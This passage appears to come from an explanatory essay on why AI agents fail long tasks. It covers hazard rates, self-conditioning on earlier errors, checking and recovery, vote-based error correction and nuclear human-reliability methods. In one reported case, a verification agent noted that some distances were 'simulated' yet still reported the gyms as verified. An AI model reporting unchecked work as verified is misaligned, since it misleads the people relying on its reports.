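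Repeated runs of the same task help show whether the hazard changes during the task. If the hazard within each task is constant, succeeding twice at a one-hour task is as likely as succeeding once at a two-hour task of the same kind. In the two-group example, the chance of two successes at a one-hour task is 81% if it is easy and 25% if it is hard. The average is 53%, which is also the success rate on two-hour tasks. If the hazard fell during a task, the second hour would be safer than the first, so two successes at a one-hour task would be as likely as one success at a task longer than two hours. If the hazard rose, the matching task would be shorter than two hours.

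Zhao applied this test to METR's records and found no evidence of a falling hazard in any of the main analyses. For the typical model in METR's newer data, succeeding twice at a task was about as likely as succeeding once at a task 1.6 times as long, which points to a rising hazard. Zhao also cites an anonymous paper, still under review, that independently reached a similar conclusion.

The evidence that the hazard rises is weaker than the evidence that METR's curve doesn't show it falling. In the newer data, the rise was statistically clear for nine of the ten most capable models when Zhao used all the eligible tasks, but for none of them when Zhao used only tasks on which METR had timed people. The hazard could also seem to rise if runs that METR launched together tended to succeed or fail together, and Zhao's check for this had little statistical power.

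The test also assumes that the first hour of a long task is no harder than a one-hour task. Zhao tested a version of this assumption on a chain of simple sums in which each answer feeds into the next. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, got the first 24 steps right in 87% of runs when the chain ended there, but in 72% when the same steps began a 48-step chain. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b did an average of 32 percentage points worse on the first 48 steps when the chain had 96 steps instead of 48. The largest part of the drop in both models came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt.

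These were arithmetic exercises, and the early steps of METR's longer tasks may not be harder than those of its shorter ones. If they are, the success rate will fall faster with length than accumulated risk alone would make it fall, and Zhao's test will show a rising hazard even if the risk stays constant during each run. Zhao proved that results recorded only at the end of a task generally can't show whether risk rises during a run or longer tasks are harder from the start. Distinguishing the two requires checking the agent's work partway through, on tasks of different lengths that begin with the same steps.

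## What happens to the error rate within a single run?

Checking an agent's work partway through requires a task in which every step has a known right answer. Sinha and colleagues built one in which even a small model can do any single step. To find out whether models fail at long tasks because they can't plan them or because they make mistakes carrying out the plan, the researchers gave them the plan and all the knowledge they needed.

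### A running total

The model first receives a list of 100 common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. On each turn it receives one word, looks up the number, adds it to a running total and reports the new total. Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong. If the share of correct turns falls, the model is therefore making new mistakes more often.

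They ran each of seven open models 100 times: four Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and three Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest got the first turn right almost every time. Yet even the best model, Qwen3-32B, made at least one mistake within 15 turns in more than half its runs. The error rate started near zero and rose as the run went on. A constant error rate of about 4.5% per turn would have had the same effect by turn 15.

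Models were almost perfect over long runs when each step only required looking up numbers, or only adding two numbers. Accuracy fell slowly when they were given the numbers directly and had to keep a running total. It fell much faster when they had to both look up the numbers and keep the total.

### Long transcripts and self-conditioning

The rising error rate has two possible causes. The transcript gets longer with every turn, and models often do worse with long inputs. The transcript also accumulates the model's own mistakes, which might lead the model to make more.

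To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones that contained a chosen share of errors, and measured accuracy on turn 100. When the artificial answers were all correct, accuracy was still lower on turn 100 than on turn 1, so length alone lowers accuracy. Accuracy on turn 100 fell further as the share of errors rose, even though the number of turns stayed the same, an effect they named self-conditioning. They suggest it occurs because developers train language models to predict how a text will continue, and a text full of errors will probably continue with another error.

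Larger models were less affected by length. With an error-free history, three models with more than 200 billion parameters (Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B) were almost perfect on turn 100. But they still got worse as the share of errors in the history rose, so greater size did not remove self-conditioning.

"Thinking" models, which developers train to reason at length before answering, did not show the effect. With thinking switched on, the Qwen3 models were as accurate on turn 100 when every answer in the history was wrong as when every answer was right. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning rewards these models for right answers, which may weaken their tendency to continue the pattern of the preceding text. The software also deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model works out each turn afresh. Gemma 3 models told to think step by step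 still made more errors after seeing errors, so writing out the reasoning was not enough by itself.

In a separate test, they looked for the largest number of words a model could add up in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not get past six. Thinking models did far better. The last column below gives the error rate that each score would imply if it were constant:

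| Model | Words added in one turn | Implied error rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,800 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 1 in 1,900 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,700 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |

These scores are from 2025, and the developers have since replaced all four models. Newer models still do worse on longer chains, at least on harder material. In *ExeWorldBench* (2026), models write code for simulated 3D worlds where one event has to set off the next. On 13-step chains, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored about a fifth of what it scored on short ones, and so did Anthropic's Fable 5.1 when using the coding tool Claude Code. GPT-6 Astra held up best when using OpenAI's own tool, Codex CLI. A constant error rate would also make scores fall with length, so these results don't show that errors became more frequent along the chain.

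### Do past errors still harm reasoning models and agents?

Thinking doesn't protect a model from every kind of earlier mistake. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models one or two failed attempts at a problem, told them to check each attempt, and asked for a new solution. On competition mathematics, most of the open models scored 10 to 20 percentage points lower than they did without the failed attempts. On one set of problems, the open model gpt-oss-20b fell from 52% to 18%. GPT-5 lost at most about six points and Gemini 3 Pro at most about four, but these two took only the mathematics tests, with 10 to 21 problems in each set.

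The losses remained when Cheng and colleagues told the models that the attempt was wrong. In a puzzle that involves making 24 from four numbers, the models' answers resembled the failed attempt in structure more when they had seen it than when they hadn't. This may explain the difference from the running-total task. Models can follow the wrong reasoning in a failed attempt at the same problem, but an earlier wrong total gives them no reasoning to follow when they look up the next word.

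*The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) suggests another reason errors persist. Models were more likely to name and reject a wrong claim when it appeared to come from someone else than when the same words appeared in their own reasoning. They often worked out the right answer without saying that the earlier claim was wrong.

Both of these studies used questions with checkable answers. *The Cost of Failure* (Wang, An and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same effect in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. Qwen3-8B completed 40% of tasks in which it made no invalid moves, but only 7% of those in which failed moves and error messages filled at least 40% of the transcript. Hard tasks could cause both the errors and the failures, so the researchers also ran an experiment. They paused runs a quarter or half of the way through and inserted one to three failed moves into the transcript,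 without changing the simulated house or the number of remaining moves. In a comparison group, they inserted harmless text of the same length.

Three failed moves lowered the success rate by 8 to 9 percentage points, but the harmless text accounted for about two thirds of that drop. Across all versions of the experiment, the errors themselves lowered the success rate by 2 to 4 points. This is good evidence that an agent's past errors cause later failures, but the effect is small compared with the 33-point gap in ordinary runs.

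In these experiments the errors existed only in the transcript, but an agent's real mistakes also change files, databases and bookings. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) froze 319 runs in which an agent had saved a wrong value, and had gpt-5.5 and claude-sonnet-5 continue them. The new agents got 50% of the remaining values right when they saw the original transcript, but 44% when it was rewritten to show that the agent had saved the right value. They got 66% right with a truthful note about the mistake, compared with 51% with an empty note. Seeing an error in its history may make an agent more likely to err again, but the agent may also need that information to correct the error.

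Agents may even learn from their mistakes during a run. According to *When to Intervene?* (2026), agents that had recovered from one error recovered from 76% of later errors of the same type, but only 48% of other types. However, this difference could also arise because some types of error are easier to repair, and an agent that has recovered from an error has probably met an easy type.

### What step-by-step scores can show

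Several studies from 2026 report accuracy falling over long runs, and some present this as evidence that errors become more frequent. A constant error rate often fits the figures just as well.

*When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (Panda, Kadasi et al., 2026) tested 15 open models, from 1.5 billion to about a trillion parameters, on 55,000 arithmetic exercises. Each exercise spells out a procedure of 5 to 95 steps, such as adding two earlier results or dividing one by another, and asks for the final value. Average accuracy fell from 63% on 5-step procedures to 20% on 95-step ones. If every model had the same constant error rate on every exercise, 63% accuracy at 5 steps would imply 0.015% at 95 steps. The measured accuracy is over a thousand times higher because it averages over strong and weak models and over easy and hard arithmetic. Across all models and lengths, average accuracy was 35 percentage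 points higher on addition and subtraction than on multiplication and division.

Panda and colleagues also located the first wrong step for ten models that usually showed their working. Before that step, the models had completed 89% of the procedure when it had 5 steps and 28% when it had 95. A constant error rate of 4% per step would give 89% and 25%, so this fall doesn't by itself show that models became less reliable during a run. However, as procedures got longer, mistakes in keeping track of earlier results, such as using the wrong one or skipping a step, grew from 23% to 36% of first errors. Many models also gave up, and on the longest procedures 43% of the answers counted as wrong were missing.

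In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) analysed 10,664 runs by nine models, including GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and DeepSeek-V3. There were four types of task: tracking account balances, following a changing variable, editing a string of characters, and following a hidden chain of links by using a tool to reveal each one. In the link task, seven models always succeeded with two links, but none succeeded more than a third of the time with 16. These models are small or old by the standards of late 2026, and the samples were so small that one model did better on 16 links than on 4.

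In long runs, Mittal found that the average accuracy of each step fell from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last third, and concluded that the hazard rate rises. But the average includes steps taken after an agent has gone wrong. When steps depend on earlier ones, one mistake can spoil everything after it, so average accuracy falls even if new mistakes don't become more common. If no agent ever recovered and all runs had the same constant error rate, 58% in the first third would imply about 5% in the last. The actual fall was much smaller, so agents sometimes recovered, some runs were much easier than others, or both. We can't tell from these averages whether new errors became more frequent.

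The same mixing of easy and hard cases affects Mittal's forecasts. Mittal reports an average per-step reliability of 61% and projects 42% success on 8-step tasks, but 0.61⁸ is only about 2%. The 42% figure makes sense only as an average over models and tasks with very different reliabilities.

Mittal also tested whether long transcripts cause the decline, and found that accuracy fell faster when models saw a shortened transcript. But Sinha and colleagues had found that showing Gemma 3 12B only the most recent turns improved its accuracy. In their task, unlike most real tasks, the latest total contains everything the model needs from earlier turns, so deleting the rest removes old errors without losing needed information.

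Failed runs often go wrong early. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude read 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents and find the earliest fault that led to each failure. The median fault came 18% of the way through. A search for the earliest fault tends to find an early one, so this doesn't mean that the beginning of a run is the most dangerous part. With a constant error rate averaging just under four errors per run, the median first error would come at the same point. It is more telling that errors often went uncorrected. In 72% of the runs, something in the transcript contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it.

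### When one error leads to more

*Beyond pass@1* includes a formula in which positively correlated errors make success on long tasks exponentially less likely. At a fixed per-step reliability, positive correlation makes success more likely, and the formula is wrong even for a two-step task. Suppose each step goes wrong 10% of the time. If the steps are independent, both go wrong in 1% of runs and both succeed in 81%. If they are correlated so that both go wrong in 6% of runs, both succeed in 86%, but the formula gives at most 78%.

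The claim has more merit if an error raises the error rate on later steps, as self-conditioning does. But the chance of a flawless run stays the same, because self-conditioning starts only after the first mistake. It lowers the chance of success when the agent could otherwise have succeeded despite a few mistakes. Suppose an agent makes errors on 1% of steps in a 100-step task and fails if it makes three errors. It succeeds 92% of the time. If its first error raises the error rate to 5% for the rest of the run, it succeeds only 56% of the time. In both cases, 37% of runs are flawless.

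Self-conditioning affects how suddenly long tasks become possible. A training method that removed it would raise this agent's success rate from 56% to 92% without making its first error any less likely, and scores on short tasks would barely change. Thinking models may have made such a jump on the running-total task. But if self-conditioning persists while all the error rates fall in proportion, success rises more gradually than it would without self-conditioning. The error rates must fall about sevenfold, rather than about fivefold, to raise success from 10% to 90%.

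The results in *Beyond pass@1* are weak evidence that errors lead to more errors. The study covers 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing. GLM-4.5 Air stopped before finishing even the first part of the job in 1% of runs on the shortest tasks and 25% on the longest. For DeepSeek V3, the rate rose from 2% to 11%. The paper calls this a "direct fingerprint" of correlated errors. But an agent that fails on the first part of a job has had little time to accumulate earlier errors. The longer tasks were probably harder from the start, just as Zhao found that longer chains of sums lowered accuracy on the opening steps.

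*Beyond pass@1* also looks for "meltdowns", in which an agent starts switching between tools without any apparent plan. Its detector flagged 19% of DeepSeek V3's runs on the longest tasks, typically at about step 17. Some of these runs may have been productive exploration, because the detector has not yet been checked against human-labelled runs and DeepSeek V3 was among the best models on the longest tasks.

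### Rising within runs, falling across tasks

In Sinha and colleagues' running-total experiments, errors became more frequent as a run went on. In METR's results, the hazard rate falls as tasks get longer. These findings can both be true because Sinha and colleagues followed the same runs from turn to turn, whereas METR's curve compares short tasks with different, longer ones.

Suppose the agent with 100 easy tasks and 100 hard ones becomes less reliable with every hour it works, instead of facing a constant risk on each task:

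| Hour | Failure rate on easy tasks | Failure rate on hard tasks | Overall failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 40% | 23% |
| 2 | 7% | 45% | 22% |
| 3 | 8% | 50% | 20% |
| 4 | 9% | 55% | 17% |

The failure rate rises on every task but falls overall. An agent that has survived three hours is becoming more likely to fail, but an evaluator who saw only the last column might conclude that it was becoming safer.

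A hazard rate counts only the first failure in a run, while Sinha and colleagues' score also includes later errors. Self-conditioning can therefore raise the error rate late in a run without changing the hazard of a first error.

Zhao compared end-of-task results with step-by-step records of the same arithmetic runs. In five comparisons on one model, the end-of-task results implied a steeper rise in the hazard rate than the step-by-step records did, as we would expect if longer tasks were harder from the start. Accuracy also fell when Zhao asked for a longer list of unrelated sums, so the extra difficulty was not limited to chains in which each answer feeds into the next.

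## How far can checking and recovery replace reliable steps?

The formula pⁿ gives the chance of a run with no errors, but an agent that makes errors can still finish the task if it repairs them in time. Over 100 steps at 99% reliability, 63% of runs contain at least one error. If the agent errs just as often but repairs half its errors in time, the average number of unrepaired errors per run falls from 1 to 0.5, and the success rate rises from 37% to 61%.

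### When a check helps and when it harms

Checking can also damage correct work. Dastidar (2026), in *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?*, gives a formula that covers both effects. If the agent checks every step before moving on, its effective reliability per step is

p′ = p(1 − fb) + (1 − p)cr

The catch rate c is the chance that the check flags a wrong step, and the fix rate r is the chance that the agent repairs a wrong step once it is flagged. The false-alarm rate f is the chance that the check flags a correct step, and the breakage rate b is the chance that the agent spoils a correct step once it is flagged. The first term counts correct steps that are still correct after the check, and the second counts wrong steps that the agent repairs. Nuclear engineers likewise assume that human operators have some chance of catching a slip.

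Suppose p = 0.99, c = r = 0.8, f = 0.02 and b = 0.1. The agent gets 1% of steps wrong and repairs 64% of those, which leaves 0.36% of steps wrong. It also spoils about 0.2% of steps by changing work that was right. Its effective error rate is therefore 0.56%, and its chance of completing 100 steps rises from about 37% to 57%.

Checking does harm when (1 − p)cr is less than pfb. A better agent has fewer errors to repair and more correct steps to spoil, so the same check can help a weak agent and hurt a strong one:

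| Per-step reliability | 100-step success without the check | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.6% | 13% |
| 99% | 37% | 57% |
| 99.9% | 90% | 79% |

This check starts to do harm when the agent's own error rate falls below about 0.31%. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) describes the same effect in models that revise their answers. If a model is usually right, spoiling a small share of its right answers can cancel the gain from fixing a much larger share of its wrong ones. *Correction and Corruption* (2026) also treats the two rates separately, because they can't be seen in a single accuracy score.

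Checking the same step repeatedly doesn't eliminate errors. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) shows that accuracy under repeated self-correction approaches a fixed limit, which is cr / (cr + fb) in the notation above, or 99.69% in this example. Accuracy rises if it starts below the limit and falls if it starts above.

Dastidar measured these rates in Leni's commercial AI business analyst. After the agent edits a spreadsheet, a separate program recalculates the formulas and a small model compares the results with the instructions. Across 397 tasks, the check flagged 8 of the 40 wrong spreadsheets and none of the 357 right ones, and the agent repaired 6 of the 8. That gives a catch rate of 20%, a fix rate of 75% and a false-alarm rate near zero. The repairs raised the success rate by only 1.5 percentage points, to 91.25%. With the same catch and fix rates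 at each of 100 steps, an agent's success rate would rise from 37% to 43%.

When the model that had edited the spreadsheet also checked the work, it rescued two tasks instead of six. This was a single run by a company testing its own product, but it fits the earlier evidence that models overlook their own errors. They may be capable of finding the errors they overlook. In *Self-Correction Bench* (2025), adding the word "Wait" after a model's wrong answer prompted it to correct itself.

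### Recovery over a long run

The verification formula assumes that the agent checks each step before the next one depends on it. In practice, agents may notice an error many steps later. Wang and colleagues describe this with a model in which a run is always in one of three states: correct, contaminated or failed. A contaminated run contains an error that the agent hasn't repaired but that hasn't yet ruined the task. In their example, a correct run has a 3% chance of becoming contaminated at each step, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of failing for good. A contaminated run can also recover and become correct again. The numbers are illustrative, but they show how much recovery matters:

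| Chance of recovery per step | Runs that have not failed after 100 steps | Steps until half the runs have failed |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 11% | 44 |
| 5% | 31% | 63 |
| 25% | 64% | 153 |
| 75% | 84% | 384 |

A single error that contaminates a run will eventually make it fail if the task is long enough, unless the system can recover. If it can, the outcome depends on whether it recovers before it fails. For example, a contaminated run that has a 25% chance of recovering and a 5% chance of failing at each step recovers five times out of six.

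Wang and colleagues conclude that long-run survival in this model depends mainly on the recovery rate. For an agent that never recovers, halving the error rate to 1.5% raises survival at 100 steps from 11% to 31%, and giving it a recovery rate of only 5% instead has the same effect. But the advantage of working on recovery shrinks as recovery improves. Once the recovery rate is 25%, halving the error rate lengthens runs slightly more than doubling the recovery rate does.

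Even with recovery, the success rate declines exponentially with task length. At a 25% recovery rate, half of the surviving runs fail roughly every 150 steps. The model also assumes that an agent's chance of recovering from an error stays the same however long ago the error occurred. Self-conditioning could lower that chance, because a run that already contains an error would pick up more errors that also need repair.

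### How often do agents recover?

Recovery broke down in several ways in the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied. Most of the runs contained evidence against the error, but in 88% of those no agent acted on it. In one case, a verification agent noted that some distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms it was checking as verified.

Noticing a problem was rarely enough to fix it. An agent or tool flagged something wrong in 31% of the runs, and agents responded to trouble in 34 of the 95 runs, usually by retrying or making a new plan. None of these responses fully removed the error. The agent typically changed its next action but kept the false belief behind the error, then went wrong again in a slightly different way. Returning the agent to a saved earlier state would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56 others, the fault was in the plan, the instructions or the rule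 for when to stop, so the restored agent would have repeated it.

Wang and colleagues have no figures for how often people would agree with Claude's annotations. In 88 runs, they could compare the step Claude marked as the first fault with the step human annotators had marked as decisive. The two were within one step of each other in 59% of these runs, although the labels mean slightly different things. The study also covers only failed runs. It excludes runs in which an agent used the evidence and went on to succeed, so the 88% figure overstates how often agents in general ignore such evidence.

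In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) collected 2,518 runs, including successful ones, in software engineering, computer use through a terminal, and biological data analysis. They had people mark the first mistake in each. Agents failed the task in 69.5% of the runs with a mistake. In 38.5% of these runs, they never noticed the first mistake, according to AI judges that read their reasoning. When nothing in the environment signalled an error, agents caught their mistake only about one time in seven.

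Feedback from the environment seems to matter more to recovery than whether the agent notices the error on its own. In software engineering, agents failed to notice the mistake on their own in 76% of cases, but they solved the task 72% of the time because failing tests and error messages exposed it. In computer use, agents usually noticed the mistake but solved the task only 19% of the time. The tasks in the two fields also differ in other ways, and Rahman and colleagues call their recovery findings "directional" because the samples were smaller.

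Other AI models are not yet a good substitute for this feedback. Rahman and colleagues asked six frontier models to find the first mistake in failed runs. The best found the exact step in 27% of the software runs and 32% of the computer-use runs. Scout, a 4-billion-parameter model they trained for this purpose, did better. When Scout chose the most promising of several attempts by an agent, success on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, rose from 82% to 90%. This method requires each attempt to start afresh, which is impossible if the first one has already sent an email or deleted files.

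Two recent benchmarks test recovery directly by having agents continue runs that have already gone wrong. In *SecondChance* (2026), no model working without help fully recovered more than 21% of the time in any of three environments. When models were given a repair plan, the best result was 34%, by GPT-6.1-sol. Some of the errors were impossible to fix, which lowers these figures. Agents can also succeed without fixing the error. In AppWorld, a simulated world of apps, 40 of the 84 successful continuations left the original error in place.

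*Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) suggests that recovery improves more slowly than ordinary task performance. From a clean start, GPT-5.5 completed 85% of the computer tasks and OpenCUA-72B, an open model, completed 5%. Yet the share of errors noticed without prompting differed by only 17.5 points between models and never exceeded 38%. The frontier models recovered from only 22% to 24% of failures. This comparison is somewhat unfair to stronger models, because they are tested on their own errors, which occur mainly in hard cases.

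The same selection may occur as agents improve. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), which tested older models, proposes that stronger models make "deeper" errors that are harder for them to correct. If so, c and r could fall as p rises, and a check that works well on today's agents could catch a smaller share of later agents' errors.

### A million steps without an error

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) corrected errors before they could affect later steps. Their task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, it takes 1,048,575 moves. Language models tested in earlier research usually failed beyond five or six disks.

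Meyerson and colleagues gave each move to a fresh copy of GPT-4.1-mini, a small model that doesn't reason at length before answering. Each copy received the strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and returned the next move and the resulting position. The system sampled answers until one had three more votes than any other. It discarded answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, since these were often signs that the model had gone wrong. The system completed the whole puzzle without an error.

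Suppose each vote is right with probability p, and make the pessimistic assumption that all wrong votes agree with each other. If the winner needs a lead of k votes, the right answer wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

With p = 0.99 and k = 3, voting cuts the error rate per step from one in a hundred to about one in a million. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, s, so the total cost grows in proportion to s × ln s. For a 90% chance of success at p = 0.99, a thousand steps require a lead of two votes and a million steps require a lead of four, so the cost per step only doubles for a thousand times as many steps.

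The cost depends much more on how reliable each vote is. These are the requirements for a 90% chance of completing the 20-disk puzzle:

| Chance that a vote is right | Lead needed | Average votes per step |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 3 | 3 |
| 99% | 4 | 4 |
| 90% | 8 | 10 |
| 60% | 40 | 200 |
| 51% | 403 | about 20,000 |

At 50% or below, no number of votes is enough under this assumption.

The subtasks must also be small. If each copy had to make 1,000 moves with a 1% error rate per move, only 0.004% of answers would be completely right, and the system would need a huge number of samples before any answer gained a lead. Meyerson and colleagues show that cost rises exponentially with the number of steps in each subtask.

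The Towers of Hanoi suits this method unusually well. A known strategy divides the task into single moves, the current position contains all the information the next copy needs, and a program can check whether two answers match. A short conventional program can also solve the puzzle, as Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge. They distinguish executing a plan from having the insight to make one, and they tested only execution at this scale. Someone repairing an unfamiliar program doesn't know the steps in advance, and two good repairs may look completely different. Before an irreversible action, the agent can vote on what to do, but it can't try the action several times and keep the best result.

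Voting also works only if errors differ from one sample to the next. GPT-4.1-mini attempted 10,000 random steps twice and got none of them wrong both times. In the full puzzle, however, a few steps were much harder than the rest, and one needed 18 rounds of voting. If a model is more likely to choose a particular wrong answer than the right one at even a single step, extra votes make failure more likely, however reliable the model is on average. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026), a study of majority voting among three agents, attributes failures mainly to cases in which the two weaker agents are both wrong and outvote the strongest.

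Using many agents doesn't by itself provide this protection. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (2026) points out that agents working on different subtasks are not backups for one another, because the job succeeds only if all of them do their part.

### The correction threshold

The mathematician John von Neumann studied how to build reliable computers from unreliable parts. *Universal Construction and Exact Self-Reproduction in Ternary McCulloch-Pitts Networks* (2026) summarises the classical result that redundancy growing with the logarithm of a circuit's size can make the circuit reliable, but only if each component's failure rate is below a threshold. Above that threshold, the error-correcting parts add too many errors of their own.

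*Odds Law* (2026) derives a similar threshold for AI systems that check their work, based on how well the checker distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026) prove a simple version in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*: adding independent checks makes accepted answers more reliable only if each check accepts wrong answers less often than right ones. A checker that approves everything or rejects at random therefore doesn't improve reliability, however many times the agent uses it.

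A good checker can greatly improve results. Zhao, Guo and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra chains of 16 arithmetic steps, and it got about 5% of steps wrong. Without checks, it completed 51 of 100 chains. In another set of 100, it checked its work every four steps and returned to the last approved result when a check failed. It completed 99, using the equivalent of about 25 model calls per chain instead of 16. With checks at regular intervals, the expected work grows in proportion to the length of the chain. If the agent checked only at the end and started again after each failure, the expected work would grow exponentially. These chains were easy to check because a program could combine four steps into one formula for the model to verify.

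As steps become more reliable, long tasks can become possible more suddenly with error correction than without it. With a three-vote lead, the error rate after voting is roughly the cube of the error rate before it. Success on the million-step puzzle rises from 10% to 90% as the error rate per vote falls from 1.3% to 0.46%, a 2.8-fold improvement, or about one and a half halvings. Without voting, the same rise takes a 22-fold improvement, and an agent with a 1.3% error rate would have a 50% horizon of only about 54 steps.

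Repair by a single check has a gentler effect. If there are no false alarms, it multiplies the horizon by about 1 / (1 − cr), where cr is the share of errors repaired. Repairing half of all errors makes the horizon twice as long, repairing 90% ten times, and repairing 99% a hundred times. The horizon rises sharply near cr = 1 when plotted against the share of errors repaired, but gradually when plotted against the logarithm of the share that escape. False alarms limit the gain. In the example with fb = 0.2%, an agent that acts on every alarm can't have a 50% horizon longer than about 350 steps, even if it makes no errors of its own.

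Gradual improvement in models would therefore usually produce gradual improvement in recovery. But detection and repair also depend on the tools around the model, which a developer can change suddenly. Giving an agent a thorough test suite, an independent checker or a way to undo its actions could raise cr from 50% to 95% and lengthen its horizon tenfold, without a new model or any change in per-step reliability. Unaided agents seem far from that level. If the 22% to 24% recovery rates in *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* applied to all errors, recovery would lengthen horizons by only about 30%. A sudden increase in horizon is more plausible in fields such as software and mathematics, where programs can already check much of the work.

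## What can nuclear and aviation methods for human error tell us?

Nuclear plant operators also follow long procedures in which one mistake can matter, and they rely on checks to catch their errors. Engineers use human reliability analysis to estimate how often such procedures fail, combining the error rate of each step with the chance that someone notices and corrects the error in time. The field grew out of work on weapons reliability in the 1950s, when missile engineers were already applying Lusser's law to hardware.

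The first formal method of human reliability analysis was the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction, or THERP. *Fifty Years of THERP and Human Reliability Analysis* (Boring, 2012) traces it to a 1962 symposium where Alan Swain presented an early version. During the 1960s, Swain and colleagues at Sandia Laboratories collected human error rates, mainly to make the assembly of nuclear weapons more reliable. They later adapted the method to nuclear power and published the finished version in 1983 as the *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications*.

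### From a procedure to a probability

*A Procedure for Conducting a Human Reliability Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants* (Bell and Swain, 1983) describes the method from start to finish. The analyst visits the plant, asks operators to talk or walk through the procedure, and lists the steps where an error could affect safety. The analyst then draws an event tree in which each step branches into success and failure, and assigns each step a basic error probability from the handbook. Boring puts typical values for skilled actions between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100.

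Suppose a procedure has 100 steps, each with an error probability of 0.003. The operators complete it without an error 74% of the time (0.997¹⁰⁰).

The handbook's figures assume qualified staff with at least six months in the job, a comfortable control room and no unusual stress. For other conditions, the analyst adjusts the error probabilities using performance shaping factors, such as stress or a badly designed control panel. These adjustments can have a large effect on a long procedure. If bad conditions made every error ten times as likely, only 5% of runs would be free of errors.

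The analyst next considers whether one failure makes another more likely, and then accounts for recovery. If people catch and repair nine errors in ten, the effective error probability falls from 0.003 to 0.0003, and the procedure's success rate rises from 74% to 97%, even though the operators make errors just as often as before. Finally, the analyst varies the assumptions to see which affect the result most.

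### When a checker shares the operator's mistake

A colleague who checks a valve may misread the same confusing label as the person who set it. THERP has five levels of dependence for such cases, and the analyst picks one by judging how closely the two tasks are related in function, place and time. Each level has a formula that takes k, the chance of failing the second task if the two were independent, and gives the chance of failing it after a failure at the first.

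The last two columns below apply the formulas to the 100-step procedure, with a checker who would miss one error in ten if the checks were independent:

| Dependence | Chance of failure after an earlier failure | Errors the checker misses | 100-step success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | k | 10% | 97% |
| Low | (1 + 19k) / 20 | 14.5% | 96% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6k) / 7 | 23% | 93% |
| High | (1 + k) / 2 | 55% | 85% |
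| Complete | 1 | 100% | 74% |

Dependence matters even more when there are several checkers. Three independent checkers who each miss one error in ten will together let through one error in a thousand. With high dependence between each checker and the next, it takes nine checkers to achieve the same rate.

*Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (Yang and Park, 2026) shows that all five formulas have the form a + (1 − a)k, where a, the degree of dependence, is 0%, 5%, 14.3%, 50% or 100%. The handbook documents no basis for these values and recommends revising them as data become available, but analysts have used them unchanged for more than 40 years.

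Yang and Park made a preliminary attempt to estimate a from the errors of student operators raising a simulated reactor from 2% to 50% power. Their estimates for eight pairs of actions ranged from 20% to 100%. Each estimate came from 12 to 16 trials, and both actions failed in only one or two of them.

They also assumed that a student unaffected by earlier errors would fail each action only 0.1% of the time, although students failed one of the actions in a third of trials. If an action is hard, students will often fail it after an earlier mistake even when the two are unrelated. For one pair, using the second action's observed failure rate of 33% instead of 0.1% lowers the estimated dependence from 53% to 30%. The 30% estimate may be too low, because earlier mistakes may have contributed to the 33% failure rate. The experiment therefore doesn't yet provide a reliable replacement for Swain's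 values.

### Later methods and how well they predict

Later methods mostly differ in where the basic error probability comes from and how the analyst adjusts it. HEART (Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique) has nine general types of task and 38 conditions that make errors more likely. The analyst chooses the type that fits best and calculates

error probability = G × [(E₁ − 1)A₁ + 1] × [(E₂ − 1)A₂ + 1] × …

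where G is the basic probability for that type of task, E is the most a condition can multiply it by, and A is the analyst's judgement, from 0 to 1, of how strongly the condition applies. HPOG's *Human reliability analysis* gives the example of a complex task requiring a high level of comprehension and skill, for which G is 0.16. A condition that could triple the error rate, present at half strength, would double this to 0.32. HEART caps the result at 1.

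SPAR-H, a simplified descendant of THERP, starts with 0.01 for diagnosing a problem and 0.001 for carrying out an action. The analyst multiplies this number, N, by eight factors, including available time, stress and training. If F is the product of the factors, the error probability is N × F. When three or more factors are unfavourable, the analyst uses a different formula:

error probability = NF / (N(F − 1) + 1)

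The adjusted formula multiplies the odds of an error by F, which keeps the probability below 1. If F is 100, for example, multiplying the diagnosis error probability directly by F gives 100%, but the adjusted formula gives 50%.

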